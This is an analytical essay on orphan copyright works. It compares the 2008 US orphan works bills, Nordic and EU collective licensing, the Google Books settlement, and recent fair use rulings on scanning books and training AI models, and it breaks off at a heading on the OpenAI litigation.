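| | House bill, 2008 | Senate bill, 2008 | Copyright Office draft, 2015 |
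|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The court asks whether the steps were reasonable, followed the Office's best practices and took place shortly before the use | Fixed minimum: the Office's online records, ownership sources, technology tools and databases, plus any other reasonable steps | Similar minimum; a court may also consider a foreign authority's certificate that a search was diligent |
| Notice of use | User files one with the Copyright Office before starting | No filing | User files one with the Copyright Office |
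| Injunction against plain copying | Allowed | Allowed, but the court must consider the harm to a user who relied on the law | As in the Senate bill |
| Injunction against a new work that adds significant original expression | Not allowed; the user pays and gives credit | Not allowed if the user pays and gives credit | As in the Senate bill, unless the use harms the author's reputation in a way that money cannot repair |

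The Senate's search rule requires a user to follow up facts that emerge during the search, consult Copyright Office records that are not online if they are likely to help, and pay for databases where that is reasonable. Neither a missing name on the copy nor an unanswered letter is enough to show a diligent search.

Under the House bill, each notice of use would have described the work and the planned use, summarised the search, and certified that the user had searched in good faith. The Copyright Office would have kept the notices in an archive, which opponents called the "dark archive", and released them only under its own regulations, so copyright owners might not have been able to browse them.

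The 2008 bills also raised the penalty for a user who would not negotiate. Such a user risked paying the owner's legal costs under the 2006 bill, but would have lost the limitation and faced full damages under the 2008 bills. This would have given an honest user a strong reason to answer an owner's letter, but it would also have helped an owner who asked for too much, because the user could not be sure that a court would see a refusal to pay as good faith.

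### Photographers and illustrators

Most of the creators who opposed the plan in 2006 worked with images, though some individual authors objected too. Photographers and illustrators feared that users would wrongly treat much of their work as orphaned, because a user who finds a photograph with no name on it has no words to search for.

Sigall replied that they were describing the problem the law was meant to solve, since nobody can buy a licence from a photographer they can't find. He urged them to mark their copies consistently, form licensing organisations and adopt tools that search by image. But he admitted that the Copyright Office's records were mostly text, with little description of what a picture showed. A user might therefore fail to find a photographer who had registered the picture correctly.

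Photographers complained that they could not afford to sue for reasonable compensation, and Sigall replied that suing was expensive with or without an orphan works law. That is true for the many who never register, but his reply is weaker for those who register in time. They can seek statutory damages and attorney's fees, which can make it worth suing over a small loss. The bills would have taken away both remedies whenever the user had made a diligent search.

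Congress made several concessions. Both 2008 bills ordered a study of cheaper ways to settle small claims, and excluded pictures reproduced on useful articles for sale, such as fabrics. The House bill delayed the rules for pictures until the Copyright Office certified at least two databases that could search by image, or until January 2013 at the latest. The Senate bill applied a similar delay to every kind of work, so even book publishers might have had to wait for the picture databases.

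The concessions did not satisfy the opponents. In December 2008 illustrators heard that House leaders might bring the bill to a quick vote. *Appeal to House Judiciary* (2008), a letter on behalf of more than 81 professional organisations, argued that the bill would strip their members "of their intellectual property rights without due process". This was an exaggeration. Owners would have kept their copyrights and could have demanded payment, though some would have lost the remedies that made a lawsuit affordable.

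The objection is weaker today. The Copyright Office now has a small claims board that hears disputes under $30,000 online, as HHR Art Law's *Easy Does It* (2026) explains. A photographer could take a claim there without hiring a lawyer, although the other side can refuse to take part.

### Libraries

Libraries wanted a law in 2008 but objected to the bill's requirement for a notice of use. The Library Copyright Alliance (2008), which represented five library associations, wrote to the House subcommittee two days before its vote. It said that many institutions would pay a lawyer to check each notice, and that the bill seemed to require a separate one for every work. Even if a library could combine works in one notice, the alliance said, it would have to summarise each search. If the summary was short, an owner might try to stop the library from adding evidence later in court, but a detailed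 one could cost too much to write.

The Alliance argued that owners gained little in return, because a user who was sued would have to hand over full details of the search anyway. This is a good answer to the worry about sham searches, but a weaker one to the question of how owners would learn that someone was using their work. A public register could help with that, but the archive in the House bill would have done little, because owners had no guarantee that they could look through it.

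The letter said that the Alliance would not support any bill with a notice of use. The subcommittee kept the requirement anyway, as the amended House text (2008) shows. The American Library Association urged its members to support the Senate bill instead. By the time the Senate passed it, that bill had no notice of use and met several of the Alliance's other requests. It protected museums and the employees of nonprofit institutions, and it directed courts to consider a user's reliance on the law.

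By 2015 many libraries had come to prefer fair use, after courts ruled in favour of HathiTrust's searchable collection of scanned books. Fair use requires no search for each title and no filing. The U.S. Copyright Office answered that fair use is less certain than a statute and does little to encourage people to look for owners. Its draft, like every earlier bill, kept fair use available, so a library could have relied on either fair use or the new law. But the draft brought back the notice of use, which the Alliance had said it would never support.

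### Why no bill became law

The sources do not identify a single cause for the failure in 2008. The Senate passed its bill without a recorded objection, so the visual artists had not persuaded senators to block it. But it passed only weeks before an election, and the House had its own bill, with a filing requirement that libraries rejected and illustrators considered too weak. Changing the House bill to satisfy one group would probably have lost the support of the other.

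After that, the pressure for an orphan works law weakened. Attention turned to the proposed Google Books settlement for several years, and then the fair use rulings gave libraries much of what they wanted for searchable collections. Libraries had been among the strongest supporters of a law. Without them, the remaining supporters were mostly people who wanted to use individual works, such as documentary filmmakers and small publishers.

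There seems to be no orphan works bill in the Congress of 2025–26. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, an American trade group, lists none in its *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), which covers bills up to 12 August. The list omits a Senate bill from December 2025 that would make registration simpler and cheaper for visual artists, so it may omit others. The Copyright Alliance's *Copyright in Congress* reports that most of the copyright work in 2025 concerned AI and blocking pirate websites. According to Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026), lawmakers may return to AI and copyright in the next Congress.

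Some of the pending AI bills would affect orphan works indirectly. The CLEAR Act would require companies that build generative models to send the Register of Copyrights a notice identifying the copyrighted works they trained on. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had used their work. Either bill could help an heir discover that a developer had copied a forgotten book. According to the association's overview, neither would limit what a developer owed, so developers would have to disclose their use of works without the protection that the 2008 bills offered in exchange.

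### One orphan novel under the Senate bill

Suppose the Senate bill had become law and a small press wanted to reissue a 1957 novel whose publisher has closed. The author, who has since died, renewed the copyright in 1985, so the novel remains in copyright until the end of 2052.

The press has to search before it starts copying. The Copyright Office's online records give the author's name and her 1985 address in Tucson, but authors' societies have no record of her. The press probably has to search the local probate records too, because it has that address. Barbara Stratton's searches for the British Library, which left out wills, might not have met this standard. The probate file names a niece as the only heir, but nobody can trace her. The press records each step of its search. It prints 2,000 copies at $16 each, credits the niece as the owner, and includes the symbol that marks the use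 of an orphan work.

Two years later the niece sees the book and sends a notice of her claim. The press must look into it quickly and negotiate in good faith. If they can't agree, a court decides what a willing buyer and seller would have agreed just before the copying began. At a royalty of 8%, the niece would get $2,560 if every copy sold. Without the law, the author's renewal of the copyright would let her instead seek attorney's fees and up to $30,000 in statutory damages, or more if the infringement was wilful.

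The niece could still ask the court to stop the press from selling the book, because a plain reprint adds too little original expression to qualify for the protection that a film adaptation would get. But the court would have to consider the harm that stopping sales would cause the press because it had relied on the law, so it might allow the sale of copies already in the warehouse. The House bill did not require courts to consider this harm, and the Library Copyright Alliance warned that publishers might not risk printing an orphaned novel under that bill.

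A university library that instead put the novel online for free would still have to make the same search first, but it would owe the niece nothing as long as it took the book down promptly.

The bill works well for the press, because even a search that takes two full days costs about $400 at $25 an hour, while the print run is worth $32,000 at full price.

### 100,000 scanned books under the Senate bill

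Suppose a company wants to scan 100,000 in-copyright books and train a commercial model on them, and that a diligent search would not find the owners of 40,000 of them. The company could meet some of the conditions quite easily. A public list of the books and their known owners would probably count as reasonable credit. The symbol is required only when a user distributes, displays or performs a work in public, so the company's private training copies would not need it. If the model gave users long memorised passages, the company might have to mark those with the symbol.

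The timing requirement is harder to meet. The search must come before the infringement, and scanning a book makes the first copy, so a company that scanned a whole library and then looked for the owners would be too late unless the scanning was fair use. The Library Copyright Alliance had noticed the same difficulty for filmmakers, who often try out a photograph before deciding whether to use it, and it asked Congress to require the search only before the first public use. The Senate bill did not adopt this change, and it also requires the search to be reasonably close in time to the infringement. At four hours a book, 100 full-time staff would need more than two years to search for all the owners, so the company would have to search and scan in batches.

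The company might also fail to qualify for the strongest protection against injunctions, which covers a "new work of authorship" that combines the orphan work with significant original expression. Software sets a model's weights automatically during training, and Giella notes that a federal appeals court held in 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The company could point to the code and documentation its staff wrote, but these do not contain the books. If the model did not qualify, a court could order the company to stop using it, after considering the cost of training a replacement.

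#### What returning owners could claim

A returning owner could claim reasonable compensation, perhaps $5,000 for a good backlist book (the HarperCollins price) and $50 for an obscure club history. The limitation would protect a developer from large awards, but for some books the developer could owe more in reasonable compensation than the $750 minimum for statutory damages.

Searching for all 100,000 owners would cost about $10 million. Suppose that 1% of the missing owners, or 400 people, later appear, and that all of them had registered in time. At $5,000 each, the company would owe them $2 million. For the searches to be worth their cost, the average award without the law would have to be above $30,000, the ordinary maximum:

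400 × (average award − $5,000) > $10 million

In a class action, lawyers could claim for all 40,000 missing owners at once. The searches would then save the company money if the average award was above $5,250. That threshold would fall to $300 if a court set reasonable compensation at $50 a book. The *Bartz* settlement paid about $3,000 a book, so searching might make financial sense for a company that expected to face a class action and lose. These sums leave out legal fees and the risk of an injunction, both of which make searching more attractive. They also leave out the possibility that a court would find the scanning and training to be fair use, in which case the company would owe nothing and the searches would have had no legal benefit.

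#### What the searches would not cover

Even if the company could afford the searches, they would not give it the right to use the whole collection. The bill does not cover the 60,000 books whose owners can be found, even if the owners never reply, so the company would need permission or another defence for each of them. For each of the other 40,000, it would have to be ready to prove in court that its search was diligent, and it would lose protection for any book whose search was not. The House version would also have required the company to file up to 40,000 notices of use, which at 15 minutes each would take up to another 10,000 hours.

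A developer could not simply reuse the results of another developer's search. The search had to come from the user, someone acting for the user, or someone who shared legal liability for the infringement. The Copyright Office had suggested in 2006 that one user might reasonably rely in part on another's search, but it still expected each user to conduct their own.

Under the bill, a university training a model for research would not have to pay a copyright owner who came forward if the university had no commercial purpose and promptly stopped infringing. It could delete the scan of the owner's book in a few seconds, but the bill does not make clear whether the university would also have to stop using the model. The university would have the same search costs as the company.

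In 2006 the U.S. Copyright Office expected its proposal to work for libraries and others who wanted to put large collections online. By 2015 it had changed its mind, writing that getting permission for mass digitisation was "essentially impossible" because of the number of permissions involved, even if every owner could be found. It therefore recommended the limitation on remedies only for uses of individual works, and proposed a pilot scheme of extended collective licences for large collections.

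## Collective licences that cover owners who never signed

An extended collective licence lets a library use a large collection without searching for the copyright owners. The library signs one contract with a collecting society, and a statute applies that contract to owners who never joined the society, including those nobody can find. The Nordic countries have used such licences since the early 1960s, at first for broadcasting. France tried something similar for old books in 2012, and Google tried to get a similar result from an American court.

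### How the extension works

As with an ordinary collective licence, many authors and publishers authorise a society to license a particular use of their works, and the society negotiates a price and terms with the user. If the society represents enough of the owners in that field, the law extends the contract to all other owners of the same kind of work. An owner who objects can usually withdraw a work. The user pays for everything it uses, and the society sets money aside for owners it has not yet paid.

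Like an extended collective licence, a compulsory licence covers every owner, but the law sets the price and owners cannot opt out. An extended licence has a negotiated price and requires many owners to have already chosen to join a collecting society. The Nordic countries differ on how many members a society needs, how it must share the money and when owners can opt out.

A collective licence is especially useful for a collection with many orphans because nobody has to work out which books are orphans. The user also doesn't need to know whether the author or the publisher holds the digital rights, because a society that represents both can divide the fee afterwards. If photographers and illustrators belong to the society, the licence can cover the pictures too.

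### Norway's bookshelf

The best-known example for books is Bokhylla ("the bookshelf"), an online service of the National Library of Norway, which has digitised its entire book collection. Kopinor, an umbrella body for 23 associations of authors, publishers and other rightsholders, licenses the books that are still in copyright. Kopinor's *Bookshelf agreement*, in force since January 2024, covers printed books and similar works published in Norway up to 2005, including translations. The Norwegian Copyright Act extends the agreement to owners whom Kopinor does not represent. Kopinor's annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), puts the number of titles at about 400,000. Norwegian publishers have issued close to 700,000 books in 500 years, so the service probably covers more than half of them.

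Under the earlier agreement (Kopinor, 2012), the library paid 0.36 kroner for each page online in 2013, so a 200-page book cost 72 kroner that year. It now pays a fixed annual sum that rises with inflation. In 2024 the sum was 24.5 million kroner, or about 61 kroner (roughly $6) per title.

Barbara Stratton's searches for the British Library cost about $100 a book in staff time. At that rate, looking for the owners of 400,000 books would cost $40 million, enough to pay for the Norwegian licence for about 16 years. Vigdis Moe Skarstein, then head of the National Library of Norway, told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that she would rather give money to the owners than spend it on looking for them.

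Much of the money does not go directly to identified owners, though. According to Kopinor's notice to rightsholders, *Ny Bokhylla-avtale 2024*, Kopinor pays authors and publishers individually where it has enough data and passes the rest to its member associations to distribute. In 2025 it collected 25.7 million kroner from the National Library and paid 6.8 million kroner of library money to individual rightsholders. This suggests that only about a quarter of the money goes directly to a named author or publisher, although the comparison is rough because some of the payments were for earlier years.

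An author or publisher can opt out by contacting Kopinor, which withdraws the title. When AFP reported on the service, in about 2014, it had 135,000 books online and owners had removed another 3,500, about 2.5% of the two combined. Most of the removed titles were school and children's books, which were still profitable. Only a few of the eligible books by authors such as Stephen King and Jo Nesbø were missing.

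These figures suggest that owners who knew about the scheme and had sales to protect could leave it without much trouble. We can learn very little from them about the owners of orphan works, who could not withdraw from a scheme they had never heard of. AFP described the books as online "with the consent of the copyright holders", but it also reported that the agreement covered authors who were not members of Kopinor. Those authors had not consented in any ordinary sense.

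To use the service, readers need a Norwegian internet address, although the library can admit others for research and similar purposes. They can read the pages on a screen but can't download or print them. If the agreement ends, the library must take the in-copyright books off its open website unless it has another legal basis for showing them. Kopinor has promised to pay claims from owners who aren't members. It splits the cost with the library if a claim concerns readers abroad, presumably because a Norwegian statute cannot extend a licence to other countries.

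The agreement does not let anyone train AI models on the books unless the parties specifically agree, except where the regulations already allow the library to do so. Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026) lets the library train models on newspapers. A similar deal for books is ready but has no funding, according to Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026). Denmark approved its first extended licence for data mining and AI in December 2025, as Foged (2026) reports in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*.

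### The French scheme and *Soulier and Doke*

In March 2012 the French parliament passed a law on "unavailable" books, meaning books published in France before 2001 that were no longer on sale in print or in digital form. The national library listed them in a public database called ReLIRE. Owners had six months from the listing to object. If nobody did, a collecting society called Sofia could authorise digital editions. Sofia had to offer the book first to its print publisher, which could take an exclusive ten-year licence. If the publisher declined, Sofia could license the book to others.

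The French law went further than the Norwegian agreement because it let companies sell the books. It also relied on the authors' silence without first requiring a Nordic-style negotiated contract.

Two writers, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the decree that put the law into effect. France's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the scheme was compatible with EU copyright law, and the Court ruled in November 2016 that it was not. Under EU law, authors must consent before anyone reproduces their work or makes it available to the public. The Court accepted that an author's silence could sometimes count as implicit consent, but only if the author had been told that someone else planned to use the work and how to prevent it. The French law did not ensure that each author received this information individually. Some authors might never learn that their book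 was in the database, and the Court would not treat their failure to object as consent.

The Court also criticised the rules for leaving the scheme later. An author who wanted to stop a digital edition had to act together with the print publisher, or prove that the publisher did not hold the rights. The Court held that authors must be able to end the use of their digital rights without first meeting such a formality. It accepted that reviving forgotten books served a cultural purpose, but said this could not justify an exception that the EU's legislators had not provided. The French court struck down the central parts of the decree in 2017.

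*Soulier and Doke* was a serious problem for anyone hoping to use an opt-out for orphan works. An author who can't be found can't be individually informed, so a scheme based on implied consent could cover only books whose owners were easy to reach, which need it least. The reasoning also cast doubt on the Nordic licences in EU countries, because they too bind authors who have not been told. The obvious solution to both problems was a new EU law.

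### The EU's rules for out-of-commerce works

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market supplied the missing legal basis. Article 8 lets a collecting society license a library, museum or archive to copy out-of-commerce works in its permanent collection and put them online. The licence can cover owners who do not belong to the society, as long as the society is sufficiently representative and treats all owners equally. If no such society exists for a type of work, the institution may put the works on a non-commercial website without a licence, provided it names the authors where possible.

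The institution has to make a reasonable effort to find out whether the public can still get the work through ordinary commercial channels. This is usually much easier than searching for owners, which the rules do not require. The same rules therefore cover both orphan works and books whose publishers stopped printing them.

Article 9 allows the use in every EU country, so a reader in Portugal can read a book online from a Finnish library. Article 10 requires notice on the EU Intellectual Property Office's public portal at least six months before the works go online. Owners can withdraw a work at any time, even after the library has started using it. Article 11 requires governments to consult owners, societies and cultural institutions about how the rules should work in each sector.

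The portal responds to the complaint that French authors had not been told, but it does not meet the standard in *Soulier and Doke*. Like ReLIRE, it is a public database that an author has to think of checking. The important legal change is that the library no longer has to show that the author consented, because the directive itself allows the use until the author objects.

Article 12 lets EU countries adopt extended licences for other uses if asking each owner individually would be too difficult. It states that publicity can be effective without reaching every owner individually. But these licences apply only in the country that adopts them, which is a problem for libraries that want to share books abroad. EODOPEN, a project of 15 libraries in 11 European countries, discusses how extended licences could open twentieth-century books to readers in other countries, and the limits of the national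 schemes, in its *Report on developing best practice guidelines for IPR clearance and instructional material*.

A company that trains commercial models cannot use Article 8, because it is not a cultural heritage institution and its purpose is commercial. A national library could ask a collecting society for a licence that included training a non-commercial model, but the society would have to agree. The article also generally excludes sets made up mainly of works first published outside the EU, so it would not help a library that wanted to make a large collection of American monographs available.

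### The Google Books settlement

American law has no extended collective licence for books. A class action can have a similar effect, because a few people sue on behalf of a large group, and a court-approved settlement binds every member who does not opt out. Google, the Authors Guild and the main publishers tried to use this procedure to license millions of books at once.

The most detailed guide to the plan is *The Book Rights Registry in the Google Book Settlement* (Band, 2011), by Jonathan Band, a lawyer who represented library associations in the case. Band explains that Google set out in 2004 to scan some 30 million library books, nearly 25 million of them in copyright. Google argued that fair use allowed it to scan the books and show short extracts in search results. Authors and publishers sued in 2005, and the parties announced a settlement in October 2008. They revised it a year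 later, after complaints from abroad. The new version left out most books published outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which by one estimate halved the number of books it covered.

#### What Google could do by default

The settlement treated books differently according to whether they were in print. For a book in print, Google could show little more than the title page, contents and index unless the owner opted in. If the book was out of print, Google could do all of the following unless the owner objected:

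- show up to 20% of the text free of charge, with tighter limits for some kinds of book
- sell permanent online access to the whole book, for between $1.99 and $29.99
- include the book in a subscription for universities and other institutions

A new body, the Book Rights Registry, would represent the owners and have equal numbers of authors and publishers on its board. An owner who claimed a book could change its price, make it free, limit the preview or withdraw it. The default rules would still apply to any book nobody claimed.

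The Google Books settlement would have included *Canal Towns of Ohio*, Harriet Brandvold's 1962 monograph, because it was registered and is out of print. Owners were to receive 63% of the revenue, so if Google had sold ten copies a year at $5.99, the registry would have collected about $38 a year for Brandvold's heirs. The settlement excluded American books that nobody had registered, so it would have left out an unregistered parish history from the same year. Like the *Bartz* settlement 15 years later, it missed many of the most obscure orphan works.

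One part of the plan came close to what AI developers now want. Selected institutions would have hosted a "research corpus" of all the scans, where approved researchers could analyse the books by computer, but not to study what the books said. Google could also have made "non-display uses" of the books, such as keeping them in its search index. If an owner asked after March 2012 for a book to be removed, Google would have had to stop showing the text but could have continued the non-display uses.

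#### Money for owners who did not appear

In the first version of the settlement, income still unclaimed after five years would have paid the registry's running costs and then gone to owners who had come forward. Critics pointed out that the people running the registry would gain whenever it failed to find an owner. The revised version put an independent trustee in charge of unclaimed books. After five years the registry could spend up to a quarter of the unclaimed money looking for owners, and after ten years the rest could go to literacy charities.

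The budget suggests how many owners the parties expected to hear from. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who filed a brief in the case for an institute at New York Law School, noted that the settlement set aside $45 million for owners whose books Google had already scanned, at $60 a book. That would pay for 750,000 books, but about five million of the scanned books were commercially unavailable. Grimmelmann concludes in *Brief of Amicus Curiae* that the other four million or more would presumably be orphans. That estimate is probably too high, because many owners who could be found would ignore an offer of $60 or never hear about it. When the *Bartz* settlement offered about $3,000 a book, owners claimed 91% of the works, although those books were mostly newer and easier to match to an owner.

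#### The objection that only Google would benefit

Grimmelmann (2010) agreed that the settlement would do a great deal of good by making orphaned books available, but objected that it treated missing owners' silence as consent to a transfer of power to Google and the registry. Google would have permission, he wrote, "to do what is forbidden to others". Anyone else who sold copies of an orphan work would still infringe copyright and risk statutory damages.

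The registry's licence to Google was formally non-exclusive, but the registry could not license unclaimed books to anyone else without further authority from their owners or from Congress. To get the same terms, a competitor would have had to start scanning, get sued by the same class and persuade a court to approve a similar settlement. Bernard Lang, a French computer scientist who sat on his government's copyright advisory council, argues in *Orphan Works and the Google Book Search Settlement* (2011) that a competitor would also have faced a practical obstacle, because libraries that already had Google's scans would have little reason to let another company scan the same books.

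#### Why the judge said no

Judge Denny Chin rejected the revised settlement on 22 March 2011. He wrote that universal access to books would benefit many people, but that the agreement "would simply go too far" (Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*). The lawsuit was about scanning and short extracts, while the settlement would have let Google sell entire books in the future without their owners' permission. He thought that Congress, not private companies, should decide what to do about orphan works. He also objected to making owners come forward to protect their rights after Google had copied their books without asking.

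Chin also rejected the deal because of its effect on competition. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Judge Rejects Amended Google Books Settlement* (2011) reports that he relied partly on concerns raised by the Justice Department, and found that the deal would give Google "a de facto monopoly over unclaimed works". He also doubted that the authors who brought the case could speak for everyone. WIPO's *The Amended Google Book Settlement* reports that he singled out academic authors as having different interests. Many scholars care more about being read than about royalties, and some would have preferred their old books to be free. About 6,800 class members had opted out, an extremely high number for a class action.

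Lawyers disagreed about which of these reasons decided the case. LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* (2011) argues that the judge ultimately rejected the settlement because of strong opposition within the class, and stopped short of ruling that it exceeded the limits of a class action. If so, a settlement with less opposition might have been approved. But Mondaq's *Court Rejects Google Books Settlement* quotes the judge as finding that the forward-looking part "exceeds what the Court may permit under Rule 23", the federal rule on class actions. That passage is hard to reconcile with LLRX's reading. It suggests that no class action could have licensed future sales of orphan works, however popular the terms.

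Chin suggested that an opt-in settlement would answer many of the objections. But it would have left out orphan works, whose owners cannot be found and so cannot opt in. The parties never agreed on a replacement for the whole class, and the courts later held that Google's search service was fair use. Band had expected the Book Rights Registry to become a model whatever happened to the settlement, but nobody has built it.

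### The Copyright Office's pilot

The U.S. Copyright Office took up Chin's suggestion that the question belonged to Congress. In June 2015 it proposed a five-year trial of extended collective licensing, alongside its draft law on individual orphan works. The trial would have covered books and other written works, the illustrations in them, and photographs. To get the Office's approval, a collecting society would have had to show that it represented enough owners and that its members agreed. Owners could have opted out, and the society would have had to look for owners it owed money.

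Any library or other user that met the conditions could have applied for a licence, which removed the objection about Google. But the trial was limited to non-profit educational and research uses with no commercial advantage, so a company training a commercial model could not have taken part.

The Office asked for comments on the details and found little support. Libraries, which by then preferred to rely on fair use, feared that a licence would make them pay for copying they could already do for free. Many authors and photographers disliked having to opt out. No American society had a membership as broad as Kopinor's, so it was unclear who would run the scheme. In September 2017 the Office told the House Judiciary Committee that the interested groups did not agree on the basic elements, and that it would not recommend legislation at that time. Congress has not taken up the idea since.

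### Whether silence can count as consent

Silence is a reasonable sign of consent if a person knows about the proposed use and can easily refuse it. A novelist in Oslo who reads Kopinor's notice and doesn't withdraw her books has more or less agreed to the scheme. But the grandchildren of a man who compiled a local almanac in the 1930s have not agreed to anything, because they don't know there is anything to refuse. *Soulier and Doke* was right that silence is not consent when owners are uninformed, and publicity cannot entirely solve this problem for orphan works.

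A more convincing defence of extended licences is that a legislature can allow a use without permission when asking is impossible, the owners lose very little and the public gains a lot. Copyright exceptions already work like this. On this view, the payment and the opt-out are safeguards for the owner, and it doesn't matter that an owner's silence doesn't prove consent. The defence requires a statute, which is why Norway's scheme stands and Google's did not.

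The details of the use matter because an opt-out properly protects owners who come forward late only if the user can undo most of what it has done. If an heir finds her grandfather's almanac on the National Library's digital bookshelf, the library can take it down and leave her in almost the same position as before. It is harder to compensate her if a company has been selling the almanac as an e-book for years, and harder still to remove it from a trained model.

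Lang raises a different objection, that making owners act to keep control of their books is a formality, which the Berne Convention forbids for foreign works. Supporters of extended licensing can reply that the owner keeps the copyright, receives payment and can leave. The European Court's ruling does not settle the general question, but its criticism of the French exit rules suggests that an opt-out is safest when the author can leave by sending a single message. The Norwegian scheme comes close to this. A scheme that required people to prove they own the rights before leaving would be at much greater legal risk, and would be particularly hard on heirs with no paperwork.

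The members of a society are mostly working writers and established publishers, and the price they negotiate may not suit an academic who would rather be read for free, or an heir who would refuse at any price. Requiring a society to have many members helps only if those members resemble the owners who haven't joined, and the owners of orphan works probably resemble them least.

### Who should receive the missing owners' money

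When Kopinor cannot find a rightsholder or has no payment details for one, it treats the money as lapsed after three years. It then divides it among its member associations in proportion to their share of the previous year's distribution. It also reserves some collective payments for publishers outside its membership and for owners in countries it has no agreement with. After three years, its board can spend that money on international projects or on promoting copyright, or give it to the associations.

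The associations therefore gain when an owner stays missing, though this does not mean that Kopinor neglects to look. At about 61 kroner a title each year, ten years of fees for one book come to about $60, less than the cost of one of Stratton's searches. Searching for each owner separately would use up the money owed to them. However, an heir who turns up after four years may find that other writers have already received her share.

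Lang would not charge for these books, because he thinks a fee that never reaches the owner is only an obstacle for readers. He proposes that works missing from an international registry should be free for non-commercial use until their owners register. This would suit libraries well, but it would also cover books whose easy-to-find owners have not registered, and those owners would lose income they now receive. A society also cannot tell in advance which fees will go unclaimed, so it would need to collect them all first and refund the unclaimed ones later.

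The French law directed unclaimed money to grants for writers, training for authors and the promotion of reading in libraries. That serves the public more than adding to other authors' royalties, but it still does nothing for the owner. Google's revised settlement was better because it put searches first and charity afterwards, and the charities had no say in how hard the registry searched. A society could follow the same order by publishing the titles with unclaimed fees, paying for searches where several years' fees have built up, and using what remains to reduce the next licence fee. Its members would then have no financial interest in owners not being found.

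## Scanning and training without permission under fair use and text-mining exceptions

An exception to copyright lets a developer copy a book without anyone's permission, so it doesn't matter whether the owner can be found. In the United States the main exception is fair use, and courts decide only after the copying has happened whether it applies. The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom have specific statutory exceptions for computer analysis. None of these laws requires a search for the owner, but they differ on who may copy, for what purpose, and whether an owner can object.

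### Searchable libraries

American courts first considered the mass scanning of books in two cases about search engines. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the federal appeals court in New York ruled on a database of more than ten million scanned books. A search showed which pages contained a phrase but, for most in-copyright books, displayed none of the text. The court held that this use was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The libraries had to copy whole books to make the full text searchable. On the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the work's market, the court counted only the harm that copies do by substituting for the book. It therefore did not count the loss of fees that owners wanted to charge for inclusion in the index.

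The same lawsuit had challenged the University of Michigan's plan to let its readers see supposed orphan works in full. The court did not rule on the plan, because the library had suspended it and nobody knew what a new version would look like. The decision allows a library to index orphan works but does not settle whether it may show them to readers.

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) went further, because Google showed some text. A search returned up to three "snippets" of about an eighth of a page each. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. Even determined, repeated searching recovered no more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. The court held that neither the scanning nor the snippets infringed copyright, although Google was a business and had copied more than 20 million books.

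Under both decisions, scanning an orphan work was lawful for the same reasons as scanning a book whose owner could be found. But the court relied heavily on how little text each system released. Language models produce large amounts of text, some of which may compete with the books they were trained on, so the companies that train them have a harder fair use argument to make.

### Two rulings on training

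In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in cases against companies that had trained language models on books. Both judges ruled for the companies on the training itself, but for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup treated training models, scanning books and keeping pirated files as separate uses. In his order, which Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) quotes at length, he called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the models to an aspiring writer who learns from books in order to create something different. The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their work.

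Anthropic had also bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. Alsup found this fair for the narrower reason that each digital file replaced one paper copy Anthropic owned, saving shelf space and making the text searchable. There was also no evidence that the company had shown, shared or sold the files to anyone else. He refused to excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries and kept in a permanent collection, and the company later settled that part of the case.

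In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. His main concern was market dilution. A model trained on books can generate a huge number of new ones, which may draw readers away from human authors even if it copies no passage. The thirteen authors lost because they offered almost no evidence that this was happening to them, and the ruling does not bind anyone else.

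Alsup had rejected the same theory, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. But both judges agreed that owners could not rely on lost fees for training licences, because an owner loses such a fee only if the law already entitles them to charge it.

### Ross and the direct competitor

The first appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival service that answered plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and based many of the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia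 held that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative because it only returned existing text.

Ross argued that its copying was transformative because its customers never saw the headnotes. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court replied that Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made the use "minimally transformative, at best". Google's book search had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted customers to leave Westlaw. The court also thought the copying unnecessary. Ross used the headnotes because that was quicker, but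 it could have written its questions from the roughly ten million public-domain court opinions it already had.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling, particularly its treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the pending AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

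The facts of *Ross* are much closer to those of a specialised product than to those of a general chatbot trained on millions of books, one of which is a history of Ohio canal towns. An example of such a product would be a paid tool for identifying antique farm machinery, trained mostly on an orphaned 1985 guide to the subject. The tool would do the same job as the guide, even though nobody sells the guide any more.

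The court's point about necessity could also be used against developers of general models. Meta has argued that books are highly substitutable as training data. A copyright owner could reply that, if so, the developer did not need the owner's book and copied it only for convenience. This reply matters less if a court finds training transformative, as both San Francisco judges did, and it is weakest for an obscure local history that has no close substitute.

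### The OpenAI litigation

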